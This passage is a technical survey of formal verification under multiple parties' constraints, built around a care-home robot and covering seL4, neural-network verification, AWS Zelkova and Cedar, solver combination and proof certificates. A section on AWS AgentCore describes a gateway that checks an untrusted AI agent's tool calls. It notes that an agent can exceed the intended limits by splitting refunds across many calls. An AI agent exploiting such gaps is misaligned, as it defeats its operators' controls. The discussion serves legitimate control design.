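An open result doesn't always require a new search. Suppose an update changes the robot's action in 50 of the 10,000 states. To find them, the verifier has to run the new network in every state, which again takes about 100 seconds. It then only needs to check the steps from those 50 states to recheck the resident's invariant, since the others haven't changed. The insurer's probability may depend on the changed steps wherever they occur in the system, so the verifier would normally recalculate it.

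The most dangerous dependencies are on other parties' constraints. The resident's proof by induction that the robot never films in the bedroom assumed the visitor's constraint that it never films in the corridor. If the visitor withdraws that constraint, the proof remains correct while the policy stays the same, because the robot still never films in the corridor. But the manufacturer is now free to leave the camera on there, and if the next update does so, the proof's assumption becomes false.

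If the verifier repeats the resident's check and still assumes the visitor's constraint, the check passes because that assumption excludes every state in which the robot films in the corridor. Yet the robot can now drive from the corridor into the bedroom with its camera running. To catch this, the verifier must either mark the resident's result as open when the visitor withdraws, or keep the corridor rule as a lemma of the resident's proof and check it after every update. The new policy fails the lemma check, and the resident learns that the proof no longer holds.

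Loosening a constraint has the same effect on a smaller scale. If another party's proof assumed an answer within 5 steps and the nurse raises her limit to 6, the proof can no longer rely on that assumption, even though the change takes her almost no work. If she lowers her limit to 4 instead, the proof still holds as long as the policy meets the new limit.

Just-assume verification creates many dependencies because each proof may assume all the other constraints. If there are twenty constraints, withdrawing one could require rechecking the proofs of the other nineteen. Many solvers can report which assumptions a proof used, and recording only those limits rechecking to the proofs that used the withdrawn constraint.

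### The cost of change in seL4

The seL4 team has an automated system for this kind of tracking. After each change to the kernel or its specifications, it runs all the proofs and identifies the parts the team has to repair. Klein and colleagues describe how much work these repairs take. The largest repairs, for interrupts and page tables, came before the team had finished the original correctness proof. In every case the kernel changed, and the specification changed with it where the kernel gained new functions, but no outside party had revised a requirement.

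| Change to the kernel | Size of the change | Proof effort |
|---|---|---|
| A call that performs a short sequence of existing calls | One day to design and implement | Under 0.25 person-months |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the existing prototype code modified, another 37% added | 1.5–2 person-years, about 32% of the earlier verification time |
| Reply capabilities | Under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year, 17% of the original proof effort |

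A capability is a token that authorises a program to do something, and a reply capability lets it answer one message. The kernel had previously created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions. It now had to create reply capabilities during message passing and delete them right after use, which broke several invariants. The team had to prove complicated preconditions for many new paths through the code. Some turned out to be false, so they had to write special-case proofs or change existing invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

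The larger change, involving interrupts and page tables, required only minor changes to the old invariants but added many new ones. Every kernel call had to preserve the new invariants, even calls unrelated to the new features, so the amount of changed code was a poor guide to the verification effort. Klein and colleagues found it a good guide only for local optimisations that don't change the kernel's visible behaviour. Small optimisations of this kind that took a day to write took two or three days to verify.

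The care-home verifier faces a similar problem when it strengthens an invariant for the nurse. Every step of the closed system, including steps unrelated to calls, must preserve each condition the verifier adds. Klein and colleagues say they cannot quantify how much work changes take in general, and these cases come from one team that wrote its proofs by hand.

### Reusing abstractions between software versions

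*Precision Reuse for Efficient Regression Verification* (Beyer, Löwe and colleagues, 2013) reports tests of an automatic verifier on thousands of software versions, in which the program changed and the constraints stayed fixed. The verifier saves the predicates it finds through abstraction refinement in a small file and starts checking the next version with them. It still builds a new abstract model from the new code, so unsuitable predicates can waste time but cannot make a false proof pass.

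Beyer and colleagues tested this on 4,193 tasks from 1,119 revisions of 62 Linux drivers, with six rules for correct use of the kernel. Successive versions differed by 688 lines on average. Reusing predicates cut total computing time from 130,000 to 40,000 seconds and let the verifier solve 56 more tasks, according to their slides. With a different analysis, which tracks the exact values of chosen variables, the time fell only from 27,000 to 20,000 seconds.

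For one revision of a driver, the old abstraction was not enough, but starting from the saved predicates instead of from scratch cut the number of refinements from 264 to 22 and the time from 27 to 18 seconds. The next revision needed no refinements and took 5.8 seconds instead of 27.

A failed check leaves less to reuse. In another driver, several versions violated a rule about locks, and the verifier stopped at the violation, having explored only part of the state space. After a developer fixed the bug, reuse saved only half a second out of 5. The old abstraction may therefore save little time when the manufacturer repairs a policy that has just failed a party's constraint.

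The benefit also seems to have shrunk. Somorjai's *Regression Verification with Precision Reuse* describes an attempt to reproduce the 2013 results with a newer version of the same tool and to replicate them in another. Reuse still helped in most cases, but not all, because refinement now takes a smaller share of the time. Eliminating refinement makes the check five times as fast if refinement takes 80% of the time, but only 1.4 times as fast if it takes 30%. SoSy-Lab's *Publications about Regression Verification* lists the full study, by Jakobs and Somorjai, as due to appear in 2026.

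Verifiers can also reuse summaries, which describe the effect of a procedure or a loop. *Efficient Summary Reuse for Software Regression Verification* reports that reusing them saved 84% to 93% of the analysis time on 3,675 revisions of 488 Linux drivers, though here too the programs changed, not the constraints.

None of these experiments tests a change like the nurse's. Her old and new limits concern the same facts, so predicates that track how far away the robot is should be useful for both. The driver studies don't measure how much time reusing them would save.

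### Reusing proofs for neural networks

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) covers the case where the network changes and the constraint stays the same. Retraining can change almost every weight in a network, whereas a software update often changes a small part of the program. The paper's tool, IVAN, works with verifiers that split a question into smaller cases, for example by whether a neuron is on or off. It saves the tree of splits from the old network, removes the splits that helped little, and starts with the remaining cases on the new network. These cases still cover every input, and IVAN checks each of them again, so the result is reliable even if the old splits are a poor choice.

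IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as starting from scratch on image classifiers, on average, and 3.8 times as fast on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. In the best case, it was 43 times as fast because it reduced a tree of 345 nodes to 28. The gain depends on how much the network changes:

| Change to the weights | Speed-up across five image classifiers |
|---|---|
| Rounded to 16 bits | 1.87–4.43 |
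| Rounded to 8 bits | 1.25–2.02 |
| Random changes of 2% | 1.29–1.97 |
| Random changes of 5% | 0.57–1.57 |
| Random changes of 10% | 0.57–1.05 |

A value below 1 means reuse slowed verification, as it did for four of the five networks with changes of 10%. Reuse is therefore better suited to a manufacturer that compresses a finished policy than to one that retrains it extensively.

Fewer studies keep the network fixed and change the constraint. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that records conflicts, which are combinations of on and off neurons that no violating input can produce. The conflicts remain valid if a party loosens its constraint, because fewer inputs then count as violations. If the party tightens it, the verifier can't rely on the old conflicts, because new violations may fit a combination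 it had ruled out.

The conflicts are therefore of limited use for the nurse. If the policy passed the 5-step limit, the move to 6 needs only the implication test, and the conflicts do not carry over to a limit of 4. They help when a party loosens a constraint that the policy failed or the verifier could not settle, as when the nurse first asks for 4 steps and then accepts 5. Elsaleh and colleagues tested a similar search, for the largest change to an image that leaves a network's answer the same. The average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and the number of images solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185 out of 1,000. When they split hard questions about a spacecraft controller into smaller ones, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds.

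*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) also keeps the network fixed but, like IVAN, reuses the splits instead of the conflicts. A verifier can split a question the same way whether the constraint becomes looser or stricter, so this approach could also work when a nurse tightens her limit.

A verifier can prepare for some changes to the network. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) replaces each weight with an interval and verifies all the networks within those intervals at once. If an update keeps every weight within its interval, the old result still applies. Wider intervals allow larger updates but make the proof harder to complete.

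### One proof for every configuration

The same idea works when the constraint is fixed but engineers assemble the system differently at each site. In *Verification of Configurable SRA Systems*, Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues (2026) study control software in which a scheduler runs many components in a fixed cycle. A configuration specifies which components a site has and how they are connected. They prove once that a constraint holds for every configuration that meets stated conditions, much like seL4's theorems about access control. The verifier then only has to check that a new site's configuration meets those conditions.

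Their main example is an Italian railway system that authorises maintenance workers to enter the tracks. They proved 25 safety properties for all permitted configurations, including four that the railway's engineers had added to the 21 from an earlier study. Every step of the control logic already preserved 21 of the 25, and the other four had to be strengthened by hand to get an invariant. The 25 proofs took 16,708 seconds when the verifier checked every transition of a component separately, and 755 seconds when it checked each component's whole step at once. A better encoding of the model reduced this to 497 seconds.

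The method covers properties that hold at the end of each cycle, but not requirements that something eventually happens. Cimatti and colleagues also do not prove that the generated C code behaves like the model they verified, and they leave that proof for future work.

The care home could treat the nurse's limit as part of its configuration. If the planner orders each trip within w steps and the controller completes it within d, the robot answers within w + d steps. A limit of n therefore holds whenever

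w + d ≤ n

With w = 2 and d = 3, the condition holds for limits of 5 and 6. It fails for a limit of 4, and the manufacturer can see that either the planner or the controller has to become one step faster. A failed condition does not prove a violation, because the slowest order and the slowest trip might never occur together. In this example they do, on the run where the robot answers at step 5.

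## Restricted specification languages and cloud access policies

The work of checking a constraint depends partly on its language, so the parties can limit that work in advance by agreeing on a narrower language. Suppose the care home accepts only constraints of the form "whenever this happens, that follows within n steps". If only one such request is open at a time, the monitor has n + 2 states, so a deadline of 100 steps multiplies the closed system's 10,000 states by at most 102. In full temporal logic, the same deadline is a formula with 302 symbols, and the general upper bound on the automaton's size is about 2^302 states. With the restricted form, the owner knows before anyone writes a constraint that twenty parties with deadlines of up to 100 steps need at most 20 × 102 × 10,000, or 20.4 million, product states.

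### Four languages for run-by-run constraints

| Language | Example | Checking a fixed policy | Finding a policy for one constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariants | The camera is never on in the bedroom without consent | One pass over the states | Time proportional to the size of the world model |
| Bounded response | The robot answers every call within n steps | One search of at most (n + 2) × 10,000 pairs | Time proportional to the world model times the monitor |
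| GR(1) | If the corridor is clear infinitely often, the robot reaches its charger infinitely often | One search per goal | Time polynomial in the number of states |
| Full LTL | Any combination of "next", "until" and "eventually" | Model size × 2^O(length) | Time doubly exponential in the length |

To check a GR(1) goal, the verifier removes every state where the robot reaches the goal, then looks for a loop through the remaining states where each assumption comes true at some point. A robot that stays on such a loop never reaches the goal again.

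Each GR(1) formula has a single list of assumptions for all its goals, which is a drawback when there are many parties. Suppose one party wants the robot to keep recharging as long as the corridor keeps clearing, and another wants it to keep watering the plants as long as somebody keeps refilling the tank. Each constraint can be written in GR(1), but if both assumptions were in one list, the robot could stop recharging whenever the tank stayed empty and still satisfy the formula. If the policy is fixed, the verifier can avoid this by checking the two constraints separately. A designer who is still looking for a policy needs a larger language that allows several such lists, which makes the search harder.

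None of the four languages can express the insurer's probability or the regulator's comparison between runs.

### How an access policy becomes a formula

Access policies for cloud storage use an even narrower language, since they decide each request by itself. A condition can refer to the date and time of the request, but not to earlier or later requests. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, analyses them with a tool called Zelkova. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, explain how it works. A request states who is asking, for what action and on which resource, along with details such as the network it comes from. An access policy is a list of statements that allow or deny requests. AWS grants a request if at least one statement allows it and none denies it, so the whole access policy becomes one formula:

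(allow₁ ∨ allow₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(deny₁ ∨ deny₂ ∨ …)

In one example, access policy X lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets anyone read any course file, except that students may not read the answers. To test whether Y allows everything that X allows, Zelkova uses an SMT solver to search for a request that X allows and Y does not (X ∧ ¬Y). No such request exists, so X is at most as permissive as Y. In the other direction, the solver can find a request that Y allows and X does not, such as one to read the exam from someone who is neither a student nor a teaching assistant.

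Users write their questions in the same language as their access policies. Suppose the university wants files to be readable only from its own network. An administrator writes a second access policy that allows reading from that network and allows all other actions from anywhere. If the real policy allows nothing that the second one forbids, it meets the requirement. Users don't have to learn a separate specification language, but their questions can only be about single requests.

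### Wildcards and racing solvers

Names in an access policy may contain the wildcards `*`, for any number of characters, and `?`, for exactly one. Backes and colleagues note that these wildcards make the problem PSPACE-complete. The earlier example of the computer's log shows why. Suppose a file's name is a log that lists the contents of a 40-bit memory after every step of a program that never turns a 0 into a 1. The pattern `*0??…??1*`, with 39 question marks, matches every log in which a bit changes from 0 to 1 between one step and the next. Similar patterns that include neighbouring characters can match logs with any other error. A policy that allows logs ending in "yes" and denies all logs with errors therefore allows some request exactly when the program can answer "yes".

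Real access policies rarely contain anything like this. If a pattern has at most two `*` and no `?`, Zelkova usually translates it into simple conditions on how a name begins, how it ends and what it contains. It uses regular expressions for the rest. But even a short pattern can be too hard for a general solver. Two leading solvers, Z3 and CVC4, could not determine whether any text matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. No text does, because the first pattern only adds a required b after the a. Amazon therefore built its own solver, Z3Automata, which turns patterns into finite automata.

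Zelkova runs all three solvers at once and takes the first answer. Backes and colleagues counted how often each was fastest on two million randomly chosen checks:

| Solver | A matching request exists | No matching request exists |
|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 959,543 | 965,092 |
| CVC4 | 39,932 | 34,908 |
| Z3Automata | 525 | 0 |

Z3Automata finished first in only about one in 4,000 checks, but these were often checks that the other two solvers would never have finished. In a separate sample of a million questions, Zelkova answered 99% within 160 milliseconds.

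The difficulty also depends on the question. Zelkova counts an access policy as public if it allows access from more than a certain number of internet addresses, among other conditions. SMT solvers are built to find one solution rather than count them all. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek et al., 2024) presents two ways to check this threshold with a single solver call. Its method took less than 3 seconds for 99.999% of the access policies tested.

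### A billion calls a day

Amazon reported in 2022 that its solver calls for access policies had grown from a thousand to a billion a day in five years. Much of the growth came from repetition, because a customer can switch on the analysis with one click and AWS then repeats it after every change and at regular intervals. Newer figures, also self-reported by Amazon, cover more than Zelkova. Whalen (2023), in *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale*, counts more than a billion calls a day for all of AWS, including checks of code and hardware. Amazon Science's *A decade of mathematical certainty*, published ten years after Amazon founded its Automated Reasoning Group in 2016, gives "billions of queries daily" for all the group's services.

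At this volume, even rare timeouts affect customers. In its tests, Amazon stopped any solver that had not answered after 30 seconds. When the analysis of a storage container times out, AWS treats the container as public because it has not proved otherwise. If the customer has told AWS to block public access, legitimate users then lose access to the data, even though nobody changed the access policy. Amazon's engineers also give the example of a smart lock that could keep its owner out of the house. In the care home, treating a timeout as a "no" would likewise be safe for the resident's camera rule but could stop the robot from answering a call.

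Timeouts also make it hard to upgrade solvers. When Amazon tried to replace CVC4 with its successor, cvc5, the new solver answered some queries that CVC4 could not, but timed out on others that CVC4 could answer. Even after a fix, cvc5 took twice as long as CVC4 on many of the easier queries. Amazon therefore kept CVC4 and added cvc5 to the solvers it runs in parallel. Merely reordering the parts of test queries, without changing their meaning, caused cvc5 to time out on several.

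### Why the statements need a joint analysis

Amazon's engineers use a small access policy with three statements to show how allowing and denying interact:

1. Allow requests from network A or network B.
2. Allow requests from organisation 2.
3. Deny requests from network B, unless they come from organisation 1.

The result for each kind of request is:

| | Organisation 1 | Organisation 2 | Any other organisation |
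|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Network B | Yes | No | No |
| Any other network | No | Yes | No |

A reviewer who judges each statement by itself would misjudge two of the three. Only organisation 1 gets in from network B, although the first statement seems to admit everyone there. The third statement blocks organisation 2 on network B, even though the second seems to admit it from everywhere.

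The splitting rule still applies to the parties' questions about an access policy. The three statements together define one set of allowed requests, much as the fixed policy and the world model define one set of runs. If one party wants no access from outside the company and another wants interns never to delete files, a verifier can check each requirement separately against that set.

When different parties own different access policies, combining separate answers can also go wrong. In *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user role called Ace, in account 111, that asks to read photos belonging to account 222:

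| Access policy on the photos | Access policy for Ace | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Allows account 111 | None | Deny |
| None | Allows Ace to read the photos | Deny |
| Allows account 111 | Allows Ace to read the photos | Allow |

If Zelkova analyses each access policy separately for a request from Ace, it gets "no" for the photos' policy and "yes" for Ace's policy in both the second and third rows. The correct decisions for the two rows differ, so no rule for combining these answers can be right for both. In the third row, the owner of the photos trusts account 111, and account 111 passes that permission on to Ace. To capture this, Barnett and colleagues' tool analyses the access policy on the photos twice, once for Ace and once for account 111. The joint analysis was still fast here, with 99% of a million requests answered within 349 milliseconds each.

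### Findings instead of specifications

Zelkova's yes-or-no answers are useful only to someone who knows what to ask. Amazon found that this human work, and not the solving, kept most customers from using the tool. Its IAM Access Analyzer therefore reverses the roles. The program lists who has access, and a person decides whether each entry is intended. For the three-statement access policy, it gives three findings:

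- Anyone on network A has access.
- Organisation 2 has access.
- Organisation 1 has access from network B.

The program uses predicate abstraction to group requests by the networks and organisations that the access policy mentions. It starts with all requests as one group and splits a group only when narrower groups can describe the same access. This takes six queries here, instead of the nine needed to check every cell of the table.

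The second finding is slightly too broad, because organisation 2 has no access from network B. An exact version would need the word "not", which Amazon left out of its findings to keep them readable. Every allowed request is still covered by at least one finding, so a customer who approves all the findings has approved everything the policy allows. Customers can therefore judge the findings one by one, which they can't do with the policy's statements.

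Amazon tested the method on 165 of the more complex access policies in use. For 64% of them, it produced at most a fifth of the possible findings. The average time per finding was under 430 milliseconds for every policy except one, which averaged 2.3 seconds. The list of findings is less helpful for spotting people who should have access but don't, because they don't appear in it.

A care home could use this idea. Instead of writing a temporal formula, a nurse could look at the longest wait the verifier reports for each kind of call and say whether it is acceptable. This would work best for constraints that can be stated as a few numbers or a short list of situations.

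### Cedar

Amazon had to fit Zelkova to a language that customers already used, but it designed Cedar, a newer open-source language for access policies, with analysis in mind. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a tension between expressive power and the goals of speed, safety and ease of analysis. The language has no general loops, and evaluating a rule has no side effects. Each rule either permits or forbids requests. A request is allowed only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it, so the order of the rules makes no difference.

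In return, Cedar has a translation into SMT formulas that is sound, complete and decidable. Sound means that if the solver finds no counterexample, none exists. Complete means that every counterexample corresponds to a real request. Decidable means that an algorithm can always reach an answer, though not necessarily quickly. One difficulty was stating that no group may contain itself, directly or through other groups. Stating this for all groups could leave the solver without an answer, so the translation states it only for the finite number of groups and other objects relevant to the question.

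Cutler and colleagues' test questions took 75.1 milliseconds on average to translate and solve. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports less than 20 milliseconds to generate a query and less than 40 to solve it. It also reports possible mistakes in three of eight example applications. SymCert provides machine-checked proofs that its analyses are correct. Modelling five analyses and proving them correct took one working day, because they share most of their lemmas. Extending the proofs to each of three new language features took 4 to 8 days.

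These measurements all come from Amazon's own researchers. Cerbos, which has a competing product, concedes in its *Technical decision brief* that Cedar leads on formal analysis. This concession is useful evidence, but it is not an independent test of speed or accuracy. Outsiders can examine the proofs more easily, because Amazon has published them for the proof checker Lean.

### Limits on an AI agent's tool calls

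Since March 2026, AWS customers have been able to use Cedar to limit what AI agents do, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). An agent here is a language model that can use tools, for example to issue a refund. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks every call against the customer's Cedar rules before letting it through.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that the gateway should treat the language model as untrusted. This makes verification much easier, because the gateway blocks a forbidden call whatever the model does. A guarantee about single calls therefore holds for every policy the agent might follow. The manufacturer can retrain the model without verifying that guarantee again, provided that all calls go through the gateway and the facts the rules rely on are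 correct.

Customers can describe their rules in ordinary language. A language model translates the description into Cedar, and the analysis then checks the translation for errors, such as a rule that can never apply or one that permits everything. AWS says this feedback makes the translation significantly more accurate, but gives no figures. The analysis can't detect when a consistent rule differs from what the customer meant, so someone still has to read the translated rules.

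Two examples from AWS show what the analysis can find. In the first, one rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, while another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. Every refund that the first rule permits is also below $500, and "forbid" overrides "permit", so gold customers get no refunds under these rules. The solver detects this by looking for a request that satisfies the first rule but not the second:

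gold ∧ amount < 100 ∧ ¬((gold ∨ platinum) ∧ amount < 500)

If no request can satisfy a set of rules, AWS rejects the set and returns a description of the problem. If two parties wrote the rules, they still have to agree on what they want. Cedar always resolves the conflict in favour of the party that forbids.

The second example compares two versions of a rule for bulk discounts. The old version permits a discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless they include limited-edition products. The new version applies this exception only to orders of more than 200 items, so it permits more discounts even though it adds a condition. For example, an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount, which it didn't before. The analysis labels the new rules "more permissive" for discounts and "equivalent" for refunds. A party that cares only about refunds can therefore keep its old result,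 while a party that wants to limit discounts needs a new check.

### What these languages leave out

The billion calls a day are not evidence that solvers can handle one very hard query. The calls are independent, so if each takes 160 milliseconds, about 1,850 processors can complete them in a day. Joint questions about many monitors are harder to split into independent calls. Whalen similarly distinguishes quick security queries from large queries about code and hardware, which he places at the limit of what current solvers can do.

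Rules about single requests also do not limit the total across a series of requests. If a rule permits refunds below $500, an agent can issue ten refunds of $499 and pay out $4,990. A Cedar rule could limit the day's total if the application included it in each request, but Cedar does not keep that total itself, so someone has to write and verify the program that does.

Suppose the care-home robot had to ask such a gateway for permission before every action. The gateway would help each of the four parties only in part:

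| Party | What Cedar rules could do | What they could not ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | Without consent, forbid turning the camera on in the bedroom or entering with it on | That filming stops if the resident withdraws consent while the camera is on |
| Nurse | Permit the robot to go to the caller | That it goes, or arrives within 5 steps |
| Insurer | Forbid movement while a person is within reach | That the probability of a collision is at most 1% |
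| Regulator | Make the same decision whether or not the resident can pay | That the robot makes the same requests for both |

Even the resident's constraint, the simplest of the four, doesn't fit Cedar completely, because it is about states and the gateway acts only when the robot requests something. The nurse wants the robot to act, but Cedar rules can only permit an action, never require one. If the care home accepted only Cedar rules, she would have no protection against a robot that stays in its charger all day. The parties could use Cedar for what it can express and check the rest by other methods, but then only part of the verification would benefit from Cedar's efficient analysis.

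A party can lose protection even when the language can express its concern. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores a rule that causes an error during evaluation. Suppose the resident's rule forbids filming when the consent record is "no", and a new resident has no consent record yet. Reading the missing record causes an error, so Cedar ignores the rule, and the robot may film if another rule permits it. Cedar's validator can catch this mistake in advance because it requires a rule to check that an optional record exists before reading it. Parties who rely on "forbid" rules should therefore insist on validation, and the resident's rule should also forbid filming when there is no record.

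## Different verifiers and certificates for each party

No single tool suits all four parties in the care home. An ordinary model checker can handle the resident's and the nurse's constraints, but the insurer needs a probabilistic tool and the regulator one that compares runs. Each tool has its own input language, and different teams may run them. If all four tools report success, the owner will want to conclude that the policy satisfies the conjunction. Four conditions have to hold first:

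- All four verdicts concern the same concrete system, with the same policy version, world model and settings.
- Words that the parties share, such as "call" and "bedroom", have the same meaning in every tool.
- Each translation into a tool's input language is sound, so that a constraint proved in the translated model also holds in the concrete system.
- The assumptions behind the verdicts can all be true at once, which fails if one proof assumes that a door is open and another that it is shut.

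Suppose the robot has two speed settings:

| Setting | Slowest answer | Probability of a collision within 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5 steps | 2% |
| Half speed | 8 steps | 0.4% |

The nurse's team analyses the robot at full speed and reports that it meets her deadline. The insurer's team analyses it at half speed and reports that it meets the 1% limit. Both verdicts are correct, but neither setting satisfies both constraints. To avoid combining verdicts about different settings, each team can attach a cryptographic fingerprint to its verdict, a short code computed from the files for the policy, the world model and the settings. If the fingerprints match, the teams started from the same files.

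Matching fingerprints do not show that the translations were sound. Suppose a program exports the closed system with six decimal places, which turns a transition probability of 0.0000004 into zero. Over 1,000 steps, losing that transition changes the insurer's result by at most 0.04 percentage points. The resident's model checker keeps only transitions with probability above zero, so it drops this one. If that transition leads to filming in the bedroom, the resident gets a proof of a false claim.

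### Combining solvers

Finished verdicts can be combined with a logical "and". It is harder to answer a single question that mixes several kinds of data, such as numbers and staff records, when each kind has its own solver. SMT solvers often handle this with a method by Nelson and Oppen. Suppose x and y are room numbers, and a formula requires x ≤ y, y ≤ x and nurse(x) ≠ nurse(y). The number solver can satisfy the first two conditions, and the record solver can satisfy the third. But the number solver also derives x = y and passes this to the record solver, which then finds a contradiction because nurse has only one value for each room.

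In general, the solvers may have to consider every way the shared variables could be equal to or different from each other. There are 2 ways for two variables, 5 for three and 115,975 for ten, although practical solvers avoid checking most of them.

*Combining decision procedures for the reals* gives the conditions under which the method works. The two theories, each a set of axioms about one kind of data, must share no symbols except equality. For each theory, an algorithm must be able to decide which formulas without "for all" or "there is" have a solution. Both theories must also be stably infinite, which means that any such formula with a solution also has one in a world with infinitely many objects. Without this last condition, one solver's solution might require a world with only two objects while the other's requires three. Each solver would report a solution, and there might be no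 shared variables to reveal the conflict.

Some combinations are undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer every question about them. Bonacina, Ghilardi and colleagues (2006), in *Decidability and undecidability results for Nelson-Oppen and rewrite-based decision procedures*, present a theory for which an algorithm can decide whether a formula has a solution, but not whether it has one in an infinite world. We can construct such a theory from computer programs:

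1. Give each program i a yes/no symbol P_i. For each program that halts after m steps, add the axiom that if P_i is true, there are at most m objects.
2. To decide whether P_i can be true in a world with at least 50 objects, run program i for 49 steps. If it halts, the answer is no, and otherwise it is yes.
3. In an infinite world, P_i can be true only if program i never halts. No algorithm can decide this for every program.

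This theory can be combined with integer arithmetic limited to addition and order. That arithmetic is decidable, but all its models are infinite, so the combined theory has only infinite models too. An algorithm for the combination would have to decide which programs halt. Bonacina and colleagues show that the same happens with any second theory that has only infinite models.

Arithmetic is stably infinite, so it isn't enough for one of the two theories to have this property. *Being polite is not enough (and other limits of theory combination)* (2025) proves this with another pair of theories. According to *Characterizing Sets of Theories That Can Be Disjointly Combined* (2025), a decidable theory that can be combined with every decidable stably infinite theory must itself be stably infinite. Parties whose constraints cover times, rooms and records are unlikely to run into these limits, but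 a party that brings its own data type and solver should check the conditions first.

### Passing results from one tool to another

Software verifiers already exchange evidence in a common format, the verification witness. A violation witness describes a path to an error, and a correctness witness lists invariants for points in the program. A second tool, the validator, then tries to replay the path or confirm the invariants. Correctness witnesses can be incomplete, so the validator may have to find part of the proof itself, and it can fail even when the program is correct. The format is designed for single runs, so the insurer and the regulator would need other kinds of evidence.

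The Evidential Tool Bus, a framework from the research institute SRI International, combines several tools' results into one argument. Tools publish claims with evidence, and explicit rules determine which claims together support another. For the care home, a rule could require four successful verdicts with the same fingerprint before anyone can claim that the policy satisfies the conjunction. But if a trusted tool makes a false claim, the rules can still lead to a false conclusion. A certificate reduces this risk because the party can check the result without trusting the tool that produced it.

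### The nurse's certificate

The nurse's certificate can be a table that gives each state s a number r(s), the largest number of steps the robot may still need to answer the open call. If the call has waited w steps, the invariant is

w + r(s) ≤ 5

Her own program then makes three checks:

1. *The invariant is true at the start.* No call is open in the initial state, so there is nothing to satisfy.
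2. *Every step preserves it.* When a call begins, w is 0, so r(s) must be at most 5. While the call stays open, w rises by 1 at each step, so r must fall by at least 1 in every possible next state. If r(s) is 1, every next step must bring an answer.
3. *It excludes every violation.* A violation is a call that has waited 5 steps without an answer. Since r(s) is at least 1 as long as the call is unanswered, the invariant allows w to be at most 4.

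If the verifier has entered r(s) = 2 for a state where a bed may delay the robot by another step, the second check fails at that state. A faulty certificate can waste the nurse's time, but it can't give her a false guarantee.

The table takes up less than 4 kilobytes, since each number fits in three bits. The conditions on r do not depend on w, so the program needs only one pass over the 10,000 states instead of a search through 70,000 pairs. It also needs a list of the steps the policy makes possible. To compute that list, it has to run the policy network in every state, which takes the same 100 seconds as before. The nurse could accept a table of steps from the manufacturer instead, but then she has to trust that table.

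A constraint without a deadline needs a different certificate. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) uses a ranking function, which assigns a whole number or infinity to each state of the product of the system and an automaton that accepts violating runs. The number must be finite at the start, never rise from one step to the next, and fall at every accepting step. A violation would have to pass through accepting steps infinitely often, which is impossible because a finite whole number can't keep falling forever.

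### Certificates for Markov chains

The insurer's certificate can give each state a risk score u(s). Every score must be at least 0, and states with a collision must have a score of 1. For every other state, the average score after one step may exceed the current score by at most a small constant c:

Σ_s′ P(s′ | s) · u(s′) ≤ u(s) + c

If we stop each run at its first collision, the average score after n steps is at most u(s₀) + n·c, where s₀ is the initial state. Runs with a collision contribute 1 each to this average and the others at least 0, so

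P(collision within n steps) ≤ u(s₀) + n · c

With u(s₀) = 0.2% and c = 0.0005%, the bound over 1,000 steps is 0.7%, which meets the insurer's limit. Finding the scores that give the lowest bound is a linear programming problem with about 10,000 unknowns. The bound may be higher than the true probability, so the policy may meet the limit even if the verifier finds no scores that prove it.

For the regulator, the certificate can be the relational invariant about twin states. The following table compares an ordinary search or calculation with checking a certificate:

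| Party | Finding the answer | Checking a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | 10,000 states | 10,000 states |
| Nurse | Up to 70,000 pairs | 10,000 states |
| Insurer | 10 million updates | 10,000 states |
| Regulator | Up to 100 million pairs | As few as 10,000 pairs |

A certificate saves the resident almost no computation. The regulator's certificate may also have to list many more pairs if the policy favours no one but has no simple relational invariant.

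Proof-carrying code, which Necula and Lee developed in the 1990s, has a computer check a certificate before it runs a program from an untrusted source. The recipient publishes safety rules, and the producer sends the program with a proof that it follows them. The recipient's computer works out from the program it received what the proof has to show, then checks the proof. This connects the proof to that particular program, which addresses one of Ammann's concerns about parties that did not take part in the verification. The care-home robot could likewise refuse to install a new policy unless it arrives with a valid certificate for each party.

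### Proofs that a formula has no solution

A solver that finds a violation can present it as a solution to the formula, which anyone can check. If it finds none, it needs to prove that the formula has no solution. Resolution proofs use a single rule, which derives "A or B" from "x or A" and "not x or B". Let b mean that the robot is in the bedroom, c that its camera is on, and d that it has passed the door sensor. Suppose the robot can be in the bedroom only after passing the sensor (¬b ∨ d), and its camera is always off after that (¬d ∨ ¬c). To show that b and c cannot both be true, the solver derives d from b and the first clause, then ¬c from d and the second clause, which contradicts c.

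Real proofs can be far longer than the formulas they are about. In *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge*, Shen, Huang and Jin (2026) compared circuits with their specifications. The proof for a circuit that multiplies 2-bit numbers had 199 derived clauses. The proof for 4-bit numbers had 16,250, and the proof for 6-bit numbers had 667,234, although the 6-bit formula had only 683 clauses.

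Better formats have made such proofs practical. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the formats developed. Early formats required the solver to write down every resolution step. Later ones let it list only the derived clauses, so the checker had to reconstruct the steps. The LRAT format adds hints about which earlier clauses to use, and checking an LRAT proof is now faster than solving the formula with a leading solver.

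### Certified counts

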